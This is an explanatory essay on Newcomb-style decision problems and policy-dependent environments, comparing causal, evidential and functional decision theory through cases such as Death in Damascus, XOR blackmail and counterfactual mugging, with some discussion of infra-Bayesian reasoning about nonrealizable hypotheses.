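# Newcomb-style decision problems and causal models that violate ordinary causal structure

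## Newcomb's problem and the assumptions it breaks

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Its standard models assume that the agent's actions affect the world but its way of choosing them does not. Newcomb-style problems drop this assumption. A predictor has already forecast what the agent will do and acted on the forecast, so the situation the agent faces depends on its whole plan, including parts it may never carry out. Philosophers have used such problems since 1969 to test rival accounts of rational choice. Artificial intelligence researchers later took them up because people and other programs can study a learning program in advance and adjust to it. Some of this work produced infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical framework by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel in which an agent reasons with sets of probability distributions instead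 of the single distribution a Bayesian would use.

### The two boxes

An agent faces two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the second box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with an excellent record has already predicted this choice. It put the million in the second box if it predicted one-boxing and left the box empty if it predicted two-boxing. The agent knows all of this, and nobody touches the boxes after the predictor has set their contents.

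| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the second box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, so causal decision theory recommends taking both. But a good predictor is seldom wrong, which makes the top-right and bottom-left cells rare. In the other two cells, taking one box pays $999,000 more than taking both, so evidential decision theory recommends taking one.

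William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the puzzle. In 1963, a mutual friend at Princeton told the philosopher Robert Nozick about it at a party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in a 1969 essay, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", which prompted a wave of papers that the *Journal of Philosophy* named "Newcombmania". The people Nozick asked split almost evenly on the answer, and most of them thought their answer was obvious.

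Later versions of the problem usually make the first box transparent. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) does so too, and notes that both boxes are opaque in Nozick's original. The change doesn't affect the problem, because the agent knows about the $1,000 either way. Nozick's predictor was almost certain to be right, but not infallible. Nozick also closed a loophole by stipulating that the predictor leaves the second box empty if it expects the agent to choose at random, say by tossing a coin.

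### Policies, histories and environments

The oddity of the problem is easier to describe in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with agents who act repeatedly and learn from the results. The agent takes an action, receives an observation, and repeats. A *history* is a sequence of these actions and observations, and a complete history is an *outcome*. A *policy* specifies which action to take after every possible sequence of observations, including sequences that never occur.

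An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of the next observation from the history so far and the latest action. A slot machine that pays out on a tenth of all pulls is an environment. So is a machine that pays out on every third pull, because the history records the earlier pulls. Write μ for the environment. If the agent's policy would choose exactly the actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ along the way, the probability of the outcome a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ is

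μ(o₁ | a₁) × μ(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) × … × μ(oₙ | a₁o₁…aₙ).

If the policy would choose differently at any point, the probability is zero. The policy therefore determines which outcomes are possible but does not otherwise affect their probabilities.

A *policy-dependent environment* lifts that restriction. It maps a policy and the observations so far to a probability distribution over the next observation. Past actions are not a separate input because the policy and past observations determine them. Since the distribution can depend on the whole policy, what the agent sees now may depend on what it would do later, or on what it would have done in other circumstances. In Newcomb's problem, if the observation is the sum the agent receives and the predictor never errs, the policy "one-box" gives $1,000,000 with probability 1, and "two-box" gives $1,000 with probability 1.

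More realistic cases fit the same definition. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) mentions self-driving cars whose style human drivers learn to anticipate, and recommendation systems whose users adapt to the systems' known behaviour. A driver who expects a self-driving car to yield will pull out in front of it. The car then faces that manoeuvre because of its general tendency to yield, before it has braked for anyone on that road.

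### What Newcomb's problem leaves intact

Some policy-dependent environments are equivalent to ordinary environments. The test is whether the problem is *formally causal*, meaning that any two policies give the same probability to every outcome compatible with both. An outcome is compatible with a policy if the policy would choose every action in it. Every ordinary environment passes because the product above is the same for all policies that choose the actions in question. In problems with finitely many steps, the converse also holds, so any formally causal problem could have come from an ordinary environment.

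Newcomb's problem passes.

| Policy | Outcomes compatible with it | Their probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | takes one box, gets $1,000,000; takes one box, gets $0 | 1; 0 |
| Two-box | takes both, gets $1,000; takes both, gets $1,001,000 | 1; 0 |

No outcome appears in both rows, because each outcome records which boxes the agent took. The two policies therefore cannot differ on a shared outcome, and the condition holds trivially. It also holds when the predictor makes errors. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the probabilities in each row become 0.99 and 0.01, but the rows still have no outcome in common.

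The same table would describe a clerk who secretly watches the agent choose and only then fills the second box or leaves it empty. With the clerk, nobody would consider taking both boxes. The difficulty of Newcomb's problem must therefore come from the causal structure, which the table leaves out by listing only the outcome of each policy. The clerk's action is an effect of the agent's choice. The predictor acts before the choice, and its action matches the choice because both result from how the agent decides. A theory that uses only the table treats the two cases alike, whereas a theory that evaluates a choice by what it causes has to treat them differently.

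Other problems fail the formal test itself. Kosoy described one of them, counterfactual mugging, in an interview on the podcast AXRP. A predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it pays the agent $1,000,000 if the agent would have paid the $100 on heads. A policy of paying is worth $499,950 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. The outcome "tails, and the agent receives a million" is compatible with both policies, because they differ only in what the agent does after heads. Yet it has probability one half under the policy of paying and zero under the policy of refusing. An ordinary environment could not produce this difference. On tails the agent does nothing that the environment could respond to, so it would have to pay the million equally often under both policies.

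### When no hypothesis is true

Reinforcement learning agents usually do not know their environment, so they start with a class of hypotheses about it and learn which to trust. A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a prior probability, then raises or lowers it according to how well the hypothesis predicted what the agent observed. A problem is *realizable* when the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses *nonrealizable* for any case in which the agent does not or cannot consider the true environment possible when learning begins.

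Under this assumption, that the prior includes the truth, theorems guarantee that the agent's predictions will converge to what happens. Kosoy pointed out on AXRP that Bayesian reasoning has no general guarantee without it. Some results still hold for ergodic environments, meaning roughly those that settle into a fixed pattern of probabilities in the long run, but she thinks ergodicity is too strong an assumption for any realistic case. Aryal and colleagues warn that an agent with a wrong model class can become confidently wrong.

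Suppose that an agent in a repeated Newcomb's problem considers only hypotheses of the form "the second box is full with some fixed probability q, whatever I choose". Under every such hypothesis, taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more than taking only the second, so the agent takes both in each round, and a perfect predictor leaves the second box empty each time. If the agent began with all values of q equally likely, then after 98 empty boxes it will put the chance of a full one at 1 in 100. Its forecasts for the rounds it actually plays keep improving, but it continues to collect $1,000 a round when taking only the second box would have earned it $1,000,000 a round.

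Newcomb's problem is formally causal, so an ordinary environment ("one box pays a million, two boxes pay a thousand") describes its payoffs exactly. An agent could learn this environment if its list of hypotheses included it. But in counterfactual mugging, no ordinary environment gives the right probabilities for both policies, so a class made up only of ordinary environments omits the true hypothesis, however large the class is.

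Another, more general reason to expect the true hypothesis to be missing is the size of the world relative to the agent. In *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, adamShimi (2021) observes that realizability is a strong assumption even in everyday machine learning, since every learning algorithm must favour some hypotheses over others. The assumption is much harder to believe for an agent that is part of the world it is trying to model, because that world contains the agent and all its hypotheses, and is therefore larger than anything the agent can represent in full. adamShimi also counts a case as nonrealizable if the agent could write down the true hypothesis but never have enough computing power to use it.

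Kosoy gives two arguments that an agent cannot even have a perfect model of itself. The first is a paradox of self-reference. An agent with such a model could look up the forecast of its own next action and then do the opposite, which would make the model wrong. The second is that an agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so running the agent takes more computation than running any one of them, and the agent therefore cannot be one of its own hypotheses.

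If a predictor forecasts an agent by simulating it, an exact description of the environment includes a simulation of the agent, and that description is too large for the agent to hold. Kosoy concludes that being predicted is a special case of nonrealizability, because our explicit hypotheses cannot describe an environment that contains agents who predict us.

"Necessarily" seems too strong for some of the cases that philosophers discuss. A predictor who goes by people's faces, or by a questionnaire, may need far less computing power than the person it predicts. Even when a predictor runs a full simulation, a summary of its behaviour can be short and true, as the two-row table is. The argument does show that an agent cannot count on having a complete and exact model of a world in which others model it in detail. This makes the predictor problem part of the wider question of how an agent should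 act when all its exact hypotheses may be false. That question also arises where nobody is predicting anyone.

Infra-Bayesianism builds on imprecise probability, an older idea in statistics and economics that lets an agent use a set of probability distributions when no single one is justified. This *credal set* is convex, meaning that any weighted mixture of two members is also a member, and closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary. For a coin of unknown bias, the set is an interval. Suppose an agent knows only that the chance of heads is between 0.3 and 0.45, and can choose between a ticket that pays $100 on tails and a sure $60. The ticket is worth $70 on average if the chance of heads is 0.3, and $55 if it is 0.45. The *worst-case rule* tells the agent to choose the policy whose lowest expected reward over the set is highest (or, in terms of loss, whose highest expected loss is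 lowest), so the agent takes the $60. A Bayesian who spread belief evenly over the interval would value the ticket at $62.50 and choose it instead. The credal set is correct as long as the coin's true bias lies somewhere in the interval. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses, which Kosoy calls laws, assign each policy a credal set over whole outcomes.

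## Causal decision theory and the case for taking both boxes

Causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates an action by what it would bring about. The agent begins by separating the facts its action could influence from the facts it could not. A *state* is a description of everything the action could not influence, in enough detail to fix what each available action would lead to. Let P(K) be the agent's credence in a state K, meaning its degree of belief that K is the true one. Let V(A, K) be the value of doing A in that state. The value of A is then

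U(A) = P(K₁) × V(A, K₁) + P(K₂) × V(A, K₂) + …

with one term for each state. The agent uses the same credences for every action. An evidential decision theorist would replace P(K) with P(K | A), the credence in K given that the agent does A.

In Newcomb's problem the two states are "the second box is full" and "the second box is empty". If the agent's credence in a full box is q, the values are

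- one box: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $0 = $1,000,000q
- both boxes: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = $1,000,000q + $1,000.

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment shows that the credence q that the box is full cancels out of the comparison. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whether q is 0.01 or 0.99, which is the dominance argument in numerical form. The predictor's record cannot change this difference, even if it affects q.

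A second argument reaches the same answer without any arithmetic. Suppose a well-meaning friend has looked inside the second box. If it is empty, she will advise taking both boxes so that the agent leaves with something, and if it is full, she will still advise taking both. The agent therefore knows her advice without hearing it. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds that the agent can follow this advice even if the friend does not exist.

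CDT looks most plausible in medical versions of the problem. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, but that a gene causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, gives smoking a value of 1 and cancer a value of −100, with cancer striking 20% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers. An agent who calculated expected value directly from those percentages would value smoking at −19 and abstaining at −2, and would give up a harmless pleasure. Evidential decision theorists dispute that their theory requires this. Causal decision theorists recommend smoking because abstaining, though evidence that the agent lacks the gene, does not affect whether the agent has it, and smoking is worth 1 more either way.

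### Why two-boxers are not rich

Two-boxers have to explain why the choice they call rational usually leaves people poorer. They answer that one-boxers and two-boxers had different options. A one-boxer who won $1,000,000 could have taken $1,001,000, while a two-boxer who won $1,000 would otherwise have got nothing. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this to the situation of airline passengers. People in business class are generally richer than people in economy, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich. On this view, the predictor rewards people for being disposed to choose irrationally, and a rational agent who arrives after the prediction has no way to get the reward.

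This reply explains the difference in wealth, but it does not deny that being a one-boxer is profitable. CDT even recommends becoming one if the agent can do so before the prediction. Suppose that the day before the prediction, an agent can sign an enforceable promise to pay a $2,000 fine if it takes both boxes. Under CDT, it should sign, because signing would cause the predictor to expect one-boxing and put the million in the box. An agent that hears of the game only after the prediction should take both boxes. Causal decision theorists accept this difference because the earlier act can influence the prediction and the later one cannot. To one-boxers, the difference suggests that causal decision theorists should evaluate the policy behind the act rather than the single act.

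### Separating influence from evidence

The case for two-boxing assumes that the choice cannot influence what is in the box. If a clerk instead fills the box only after seeing the choice, CDT recommends taking one box. A causal decision theorist therefore needs a way to tell the two situations apart.

One way to formulate causal decision theory (CDT) uses counterfactuals, statements about what would happen if the agent acted differently. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* illustrates how counterfactuals differ from evidence. If I learn that I own a Rolex, I should become more confident that I am rich, since mostly rich people own them. But if I were to buy a Rolex, I would be poorer. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper built a version of CDT that weights each outcome by the agent's credence that the outcome would follow if it performed the act. To evaluate such a counterfactual,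 David Lewis kept actual history fixed until shortly before the act, allowed a small breach of the laws of nature to let the act occur, and then let the laws run as usual. By that rule, the opaque box would have held the same sum whichever choice the agent made.

Another way is to draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's way of deciding to both its choice and the prediction, and the prediction determines the contents of the box. To evaluate a choice, the theorist sets it directly and deletes the arrow leading into it. Unlike in the clerk's game, no path runs from the choice to the box, so the contents keep their old probability.

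What CDT recommends can depend on which causal notion it uses. Kment describes an agent with a button that will improve the world tomorrow. If the agent does not press it, Mary will certainly press hers, with the same result, and only the first press has any effect. Pressing would cause the improvement, so a rule that selects the act with the best effects favours pressing. But the world will improve either way, and an agent who does not care who gets the credit has no reason to press. The counterfactual version of CDT handles this case correctly because it compares what would happen under each option.

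### Death in Damascus

A man meets Death in the market at Damascus. Death looks surprised and says he is coming for the man tomorrow. The man rides all night to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there, because the appointment was always in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper turned the story into a decision problem. Death predicts people's movements almost perfectly, and he wrote the meeting place in his appointment book weeks ago. The man must choose between the two cities, knowing his choice cannot change the book.

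Fusco gives survival a value of 10 and death a value of 0. If the man starts with a credence of 0.6 that the book says Damascus, Aleppo is worth 6 to him and Damascus 4. So he sets off for Aleppo. But as he becomes more confident that he will end up there, he should also become more confident that Death predicted it. If his probability of going to Aleppo is p, and Death never errs, the values are

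- Aleppo: 10 × (1 − p)
- Damascus: 10 × p.

Once he is sure of going to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 0 and Damascus is worth 10. If he becomes sure of going to Damascus instead, the values reverse. A choice is *ratifiable* if it still looks best once the agent is sure of making it, and in this problem neither city is ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is ratifiable. An agent who leans towards taking both boxes becomes more pessimistic about the million, but two-boxing stays $1,000 ahead however sure the agent becomes.

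Brian Skyrms proposed in 1990 that the agent should keep deliberating until its inclinations stop changing. It computes the value of each act, shifts probability towards any act that beats the average of its current inclinations, revises its beliefs about the prediction to match, and starts again. One of his rules, as Fusco reports it, gives an act the new probability

(k × old probability + c) ÷ (k + C),

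where c is the amount by which the act beats the average (or zero if it does not), C is the total of these amounts over all acts, and k controls how cautiously the agent moves. With k = 10, the man's probability of going to Aleppo rises from 0.40 to 0.46, then to 0.48, and approaches 0.50. At that point both cities are worth 5 and he has no reason to lean further either way.

He still has to go somewhere. If he can perform a *mixed act*, such as tossing a coin and acting on the result, he can carry out the even mixture directly. Otherwise, his deliberation ends in indecision. Frank Arntzenius accepts this, because he thinks decision theory should only prescribe how confident agents should be in each of their acts. His view is consistent, but it leaves the man without advice on which road to take.

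Tossing the coin saves nobody if Death can foresee how it will land, although the formula still assigns the toss a value of 5. If Death cannot foresee it, a man who tosses the coin survives half the time, while a man who picks a city in any other way almost always dies. Yet CDT gives the man no reason to pay even a penny for the coin, because his credences in the two possible entries in the book add up to 1, so at least one city is already worth 5 or more. Arif Ahmed built an objection on this point in "Dicing with Death" (2014). Kment lists it among the difficulties for existing versions of CDT that he does not claim to resolve with his own theory.

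### Bets on the past and on the laws of nature

In Death in Damascus every option is bad, so a defender of CDT can blame the situation. Ahmed also devised cases in which one option is plainly good and CDT recommends the other. In Kment's version of the first case, an agent can raise its arm or keep it down. Each option is a bet on the proposition P that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of nature, guarantees that the arm stays down.

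| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Keep it down | win $1 | lose $10 |

The agent is certain of determinism, the view that the laws and any earlier state of the universe fix everything that happens. It is also certain that it cannot influence yesterday or the laws. If its credence in P is p, CDT values raising the arm at 11p − 1 dollars and keeping it down at 11p − 10. Raising it is therefore worth $9 more for every p, by the same reasoning that made two-boxing worth $1,000 more for every q. But P is true exactly when the arm stays down, so the top-left and bottom-right cells describe impossible events. The agent is certain to lose $1 if it raises its arm and to win $1 if it keeps it down.

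A causal decision theorist might hope to repair the theory with a better account of counterfactuals. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, proved a limit on what such repairs can achieve. He considers two problems in which the agent either raises its hand or keeps it down. Let D be a deterministic theory of physics the agent thinks is probably true. In the first problem, raising the hand is a bet that D is true and keeping it down is a bet that D is false, with equal prizes. Raising the hand seems obviously right.

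The second problem has the same structure as Newcomb's. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that the agent raises its hand now. The agent receives a large prize M if H is true, and a small prize T if it keeps its hand down. The agent cannot influence the state of the world in 1900, so a causal decision theorist should want it to keep its hand down and collect T.

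Elga's proof covers every theory that evaluates an act by its expected value on the supposition that the agent performs it. These theories include evidential decision theory and most versions of CDT, which differ in how they understand "supposition". Applying any such theory requires filling in the following table of probabilities.

| | H and D | H without D | D without H | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
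| Supposing hand up | a | b | 0 | c |
| Supposing hand down | 0 | d | e | f |

The zeros are there because, if D is true, the agent raises its hand exactly when H is true. The agent raises its hand in the first problem only if a is greater than d + f. In the second problem, raising the hand is worth M(a + b) and keeping it down is worth Md + T. Keeping it down is better however small T is compared with M only if a + b is at most d. So a is greater than d + f but at most d − b, which means b + f is less than zero. This is impossible because b and f are probabilities.

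A causal decision theorist must therefore reject the obvious bet on physics, two-boxing in the 1900 problem, or the whole family of theories that value acts by supposition. Elga, himself a causal decision theorist, sees drawbacks in every option and does not choose among them.

Fusco argues that the conflict disappears once the agent deliberates. The proof uses the same credences for both problems, but learning about the prizes can change what the agent expects to do, as it did on the road to Aleppo. In the bet on physics, the agent becomes confident that it will raise its hand, which makes it more confident in H. In the 1900 problem, it becomes confident that it will keep its hand down, which makes it less confident in H. The agent can start both problems with the same credences and make both choices a causal decision theorist wants, because its credences differ by the time it acts. If it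 faces both problems at once, the prizes add up and it weighs one against the other. An agent that is nearly certain of D should raise its hand if the bet on physics pays $2,000 and T is $1,000, and keep it down if the bet pays only $100.

Skyrms has the agent move towards whichever option currently looks better, while Fusco requires only that the final choice be ratifiable. Suppose that a predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected the agent to stay there, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected it to go there. An agent that begins 75% confident of staying values Hoboken at $7.50 and Secaucus at $3.75, so under Skyrms's rules it stays. Fusco also permits it to take the bus to Secaucus, because Secaucus will look better once the agent is confident of going there.

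This answers Elga's proof, but it does not help with Ahmed's bet on the past. In that bet, raising the arm is ahead by $9 whatever the agent expects to do, so further deliberation still ends in a certain loss. James Joyce defends CDT's recommendation in a closely related case. He argues that if determinism is true, one of the two options was never open to the agent, so there was no real decision to make. The agent should therefore consider only what would happen if determinism were false. Kment replies with another bet, offered to an agent who is almost sure that determinism is true. Betting on determinism pays $1,000,000 if it is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1,000,000 if it is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, the agent should consider only the case where determinism is false, and so should bet against it, risking $1,000,000 at very bad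 odds to win $1.

Kment's own solution changes the theory so that the agent evaluates each option on the assumption that the option is compatible with all the facts the agent cannot influence, including the past and the laws. This gives the same answers as evidential decision theory if the agent is certain that those facts determine its action, and the same answers as CDT if it is certain that they do not. Otherwise the agent uses a weighted average of the two. In Ahmed's bet, this gives the correct values of −$1 for raising the arm and $1 for keeping it down.

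The drawback of Kment's theory is that the values of the options jump suddenly when the agent comes to believe that the past fully determines its choice. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent's credence that the opaque box is full is one half. If the agent believes that the past gives its choice a probability of 99.99%, the theory values taking one box at $500,000 and taking both at $501,000. If it believes that the past determines its choice completely, the values become $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that the credences on which these values depend also jump, since an option that the past rules out entirely is different from one that it makes very unlikely. This explains the jump, but it is still odd that a difference of 0.01 percentage points should change each value by $490,000.

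### Whether the causal facts are as described

So far, both sides have agreed that the choice does not cause the contents of the box. Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, question this. They begin with Michael Dummett's 1954 example of a man who finds that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it never contains a bill. He keeps this up for months and can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational to go on saying "Click!", even though somebody posted the letter the day before. If saying it costs two pence, the example becomes a Newcomb problem, because silence saves two pence whether or not the envelope contains a bill.

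Dummett called this connection "quasi-causal" in 1954, but by 1964 he was willing to call it backward causation. If he was right in 1964, a causal decision theorist should pay the two pence, and may have to take one box in Newcomb's problem for the same reason.

A theorist who rejects that description has to say what makes something a cause. She might insist that causes never come later than their effects. Price and Liu then ask why an agent should let causation in that sense guide its choices, when people who ignore it reliably end up richer. Or she might say that A causes B when doing A is a sensible way to get B. But then she has to know whether one-boxing is sensible before she can know what it causes, so CDT cannot help her decide. If she stipulates that causation works normally in the example, she again has to explain why an agent should care about normal causation. Appealing to counterfactuals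 doesn't settle the dispute either, since a one-boxer can maintain that the box would have been empty if she had taken both.

Price and Liu do not use this argument against CDT in the smoking case. People who quit smoking to avoid cancer are as likely to carry the gene as they would have been otherwise, so they lose the pleasure of smoking and are no healthier. The dispute is only about cases where both sides agree that one-boxers do better.

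A defender can still offer some reply. Dummett's example depends on the pattern having no ordinary explanation, whereas a predictor who has studied the agent's brain provides one. The friend who has looked in the box also gives us a reason, independent of the order of events, to care about the distinction, because somebody could already know what the box contains and would give the same advice in either case. But one-boxers still get rich even when there is an ordinary explanation for it, so Price and Liu's challenge remains.

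Physics raises a related difficulty without any predictor. Cavalcanti considers two people who each choose a measurement, A and B, and get results a and b. If neither person's choice can influence the other's result, a causal decision theorist should bet using the probabilities

P(a, b | A, B) = Σ P(K) × P(a | A, K) × P(b | B, K),

where the sum runs over the states K. Physicists know this formula from *local hidden-variable theories*, which try to explain quantum results by unobserved facts that the particles carry with them. John Bell proved in 1964 that no theory of this form can reproduce everything that quantum mechanics predicts for entangled particles, whose results remain correlated at a distance. Experiments agree with quantum mechanics.

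An agent who must use this formula will therefore sometimes bet against results that it has seen many times. More evidence doesn't help, because every set of credences in the states gives probabilities of the same restricted form. Cavalcanti argues that, in some feasible games, any credence above zero in certain causal accounts of quantum phenomena leads to a bad bet. The agent can avoid this by accepting an account in which one person's choice influences the other's result. But then its bets depend on which hidden causal account it believes, even when the accounts predict the same experimental results.

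### What a defender can still hold

A causal decision theorist can still take both boxes in the original problem. Even on Kment's theory, an agent that is certain the past does not determine its choice should do so, however good the predictor is. The arguments from the $1,000 difference and the friend's advice are still as sound there. In the deterministic cases, the causal decision theorist has to either adopt a hybrid theory like Kment's or accept some bets that look foolish, as Joyce does. The quantum case may require revising what the agent counts as beyond its influence, but a theory of rational choice can remain tenable when the physics it takes as input changes.

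The defence is weakest for an agent that knows it is a deterministic program and that the predictor has read its code. Its code and inputs were fixed before it chose, so it should regard its choice as determined by facts it cannot influence, and Kment's theory then tells it to take one box. A defender who still recommends both boxes must accept that every program that takes both gets $1,000 if the predictor reads its code correctly. She can say that each program did the best it could with the boxes in front of it, but she cannot use this to advise someone who is deciding which program to write.

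## Evidential and functional decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) values an action by how good it would be to learn that one is about to take it. It uses the same states and outcome values as CDT, but weights each state by the agent's credence in that state given the action:

U(A) = P(K₁ | A) × V(A, K₁) + P(K₂ | A) × V(A, K₂) + …

In Newcomb's problem, taking only the second box is evidence that the predictor filled it, so the two choices get different weights. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, the values are

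- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

EDT also recommends taking one box against far less accurate predictors. If the predictor is right with probability r, the expected payoff is $1,000,000r for taking one box and $1,001,000 − $1,000,000r for taking both. These are equal when r is 0.5005, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box against any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

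EDT does not mention causes, so it avoids the disputes about counterfactuals and backward causation. But it cannot disregard a correlation that the agent is unable to exploit. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates this with an agent that can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray reverses the agent's choice, and the agent must then pay $1,000 for a medical check. Suppose the agent is almost sure that it will take the $1. Taking the $100 would then be strong evidence of a cosmic ray, so EDT values it at about −$900, and the agent takes the $1. An agent that began by expecting to take the $100 would have taken it. If the agent is completely certain of its choice, EDT cannot assign a value to the alternative, because a probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined.

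### Managing the news

David Lewis accused EDT of recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news", citing Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, accept the accusation but think Newcomb's problem is the wrong case to cite, because some rival theories also recommend taking one box.

The smoking example also has problems. Ellery Eells argued that a gene can make people smoke only through their desires. An agent that feels the craving, or "tickle", therefore already has the evidence that it may carry the gene. Among people with the same craving, smokers and abstainers are equally likely to carry the gene, so EDT recommends smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares raise another problem. If everyone in the population followed EDT and abstained, there would be no correlation between smoking and the gene. They advise philosophers to abandon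 the example.

The tickle defence can also change EDT's recommendation in Newcomb's problem. If an agent knows its own inclinations well enough, its final choice may give it no further evidence about the prediction, and EDT then recommends taking both boxes, a result some philosophers want. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) credits Huttegger with a recent theory of deliberation that reconciles the recommendations of EDT and CDT. A problem in which self-knowledge makes no difference would test EDT more clearly.

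### XOR blackmail

An agent hears a rumour that its house has termites. The chance that this is true is 1%, and the damage would come to $1,000,000. A predictor known for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true, and also predicts how the agent would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these statements is true:

- The house has no termites, and the agent will pay on receiving the letter.
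- The house has termites, and the agent will not pay on receiving the letter.

The letter explains this rule, and the agent who receives it has to decide whether to pay. "XOR" means "exclusive or", which requires exactly one of two statements to be true. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an earlier version, in which the victim is a stock-trading program and the rumour is about a chief executive.

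If the predictor never errs, the two policies lead to these results:

| Policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the letter comes | no letter, lose $1,000,000 | letter, lose $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse if the letter comes | letter, lose $1,000,000 | no letter, lose nothing | $10,000 |

EDT recommends paying. Given the letter, paying means the house is sound and the agent loses only $1,000, while refusing means it has termites and the agent loses $1,000,000. The tickle defence does not change this recommendation, because the reasoning still works for an agent that understands its own motives perfectly. CDT recommends refusing, because paying cannot remove termites. If the agent's credence in termites is t, refusing has an expected cost of $1,000,000t, and paying costs $1,000 more.

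Among people who receive the letter, those who pay the blackmailer lose far less than those who refuse. An evidential decision theorist might defend paying on this ground, as one-boxers defend their choice. But of 10,000 agents who would pay, about 9,900 receive the letter, compared with about 100 of 10,000 who would refuse. Termites infest about 100 houses in each group, so the agents who would pay lose about $9.9 million more in total, all of it to the blackmailer.

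XOR blackmail is not formally causal. The policies of paying and refusing differ only in what the agent does after receiving a letter, so the outcome "no letter, termites" is compatible with both. Yet its probability is 0.01 under paying and zero under refusing. "No letter, no termites" is also compatible with both, but its probability is zero under paying and 0.99 under refusing. In an ordinary environment, the letter would have to arrive equally often under both policies, because the agent has done nothing relevant before it arrives.

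A CDT agent gets the better result here even though it misdescribes the predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine asking the agent what would have happened if it had paid. It answers that the letter would still have come and the house would still have had termites. But the letter would then have been false, which is impossible because the predictor never errs.

### Counterfactual mugging

CDT and EDT both do badly in counterfactual mugging, the coin-toss problem in which the predictor asks for $100 on heads and, on tails, rewards only agents that would have paid. Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, introduced it with a prize of $10,000 instead of $1,000,000. (Nesov has the predictor ask for the money on tails, but swapping the sides changes nothing.) Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

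0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing.

Suppose the agent has seen the coin land heads. Paying would only cause the agent to lose $100, so CDT recommends refusing. EDT conditions on the observation. Given heads, the chance of receiving $10,000 is zero whether or not the agent pays, so EDT values paying at −$100 and refusing at $0. Both kinds of agent therefore refuse. The predictor foresees this, so neither receives anything if the coin lands tails.

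Either agent would have signed a binding contract to pay had it known about the game before the predictor acted. Nesov removes this option by having the agent learn of the game only after the toss. He also stipulates that paying brings no later benefit, so the agent cannot justify it as a way to build its reputation.

Refusing looks sensible to someone who knows that the coin landed heads, but in a symmetrical version of the problem, the advantage of paying no longer depends on the coin. Whichever side comes up, the predictor asks for $100 and then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid on the other side. In either case, an agent that always pays ends up with $9,900, while one that always refuses ends up with nothing. CDT and EDT still recommend refusing once the coin has landed, because the prize depends on what the agent would have done on the other side.

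### Intervening on the decision procedure

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) to agree with EDT in Newcomb's problem but not in its response to the blackmailer. Levinstein and Soares later presented the theory in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020). FDT treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function whose inputs are the agent's beliefs, goals and observations. The agent considers what would happen if the function returned each possible output, and chooses the output with the best results.

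Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and its predictor to two calculators that are both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one can infer what the other will show. Both results depend on the same function, a relation they call *subjunctive dependence*. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent is related to the agent in this way, but a gene that merely makes people like cigarettes is not, because it does not compute what the agent will decide.

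FDT can use the same kind of graph as CDT. Where CDT sets the action and deletes the arrow leading into it, FDT sets the output of the agent's procedure:

U(A) = P(K₁ | do(output = A)) × V(A, K₁) + P(K₂ | do(output = A)) × V(A, K₂) + …

The word "do" marks the intervention. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the output to both the choice and the prediction. Setting the output to "one box" therefore makes the second box 99% likely to be full, and setting it to "both boxes" makes it 1% likely. The expected values are again $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. In the smoking case, no arrow runs from the output to the gene, so FDT recommends smoking.

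| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | take both boxes | take one box | take one box |
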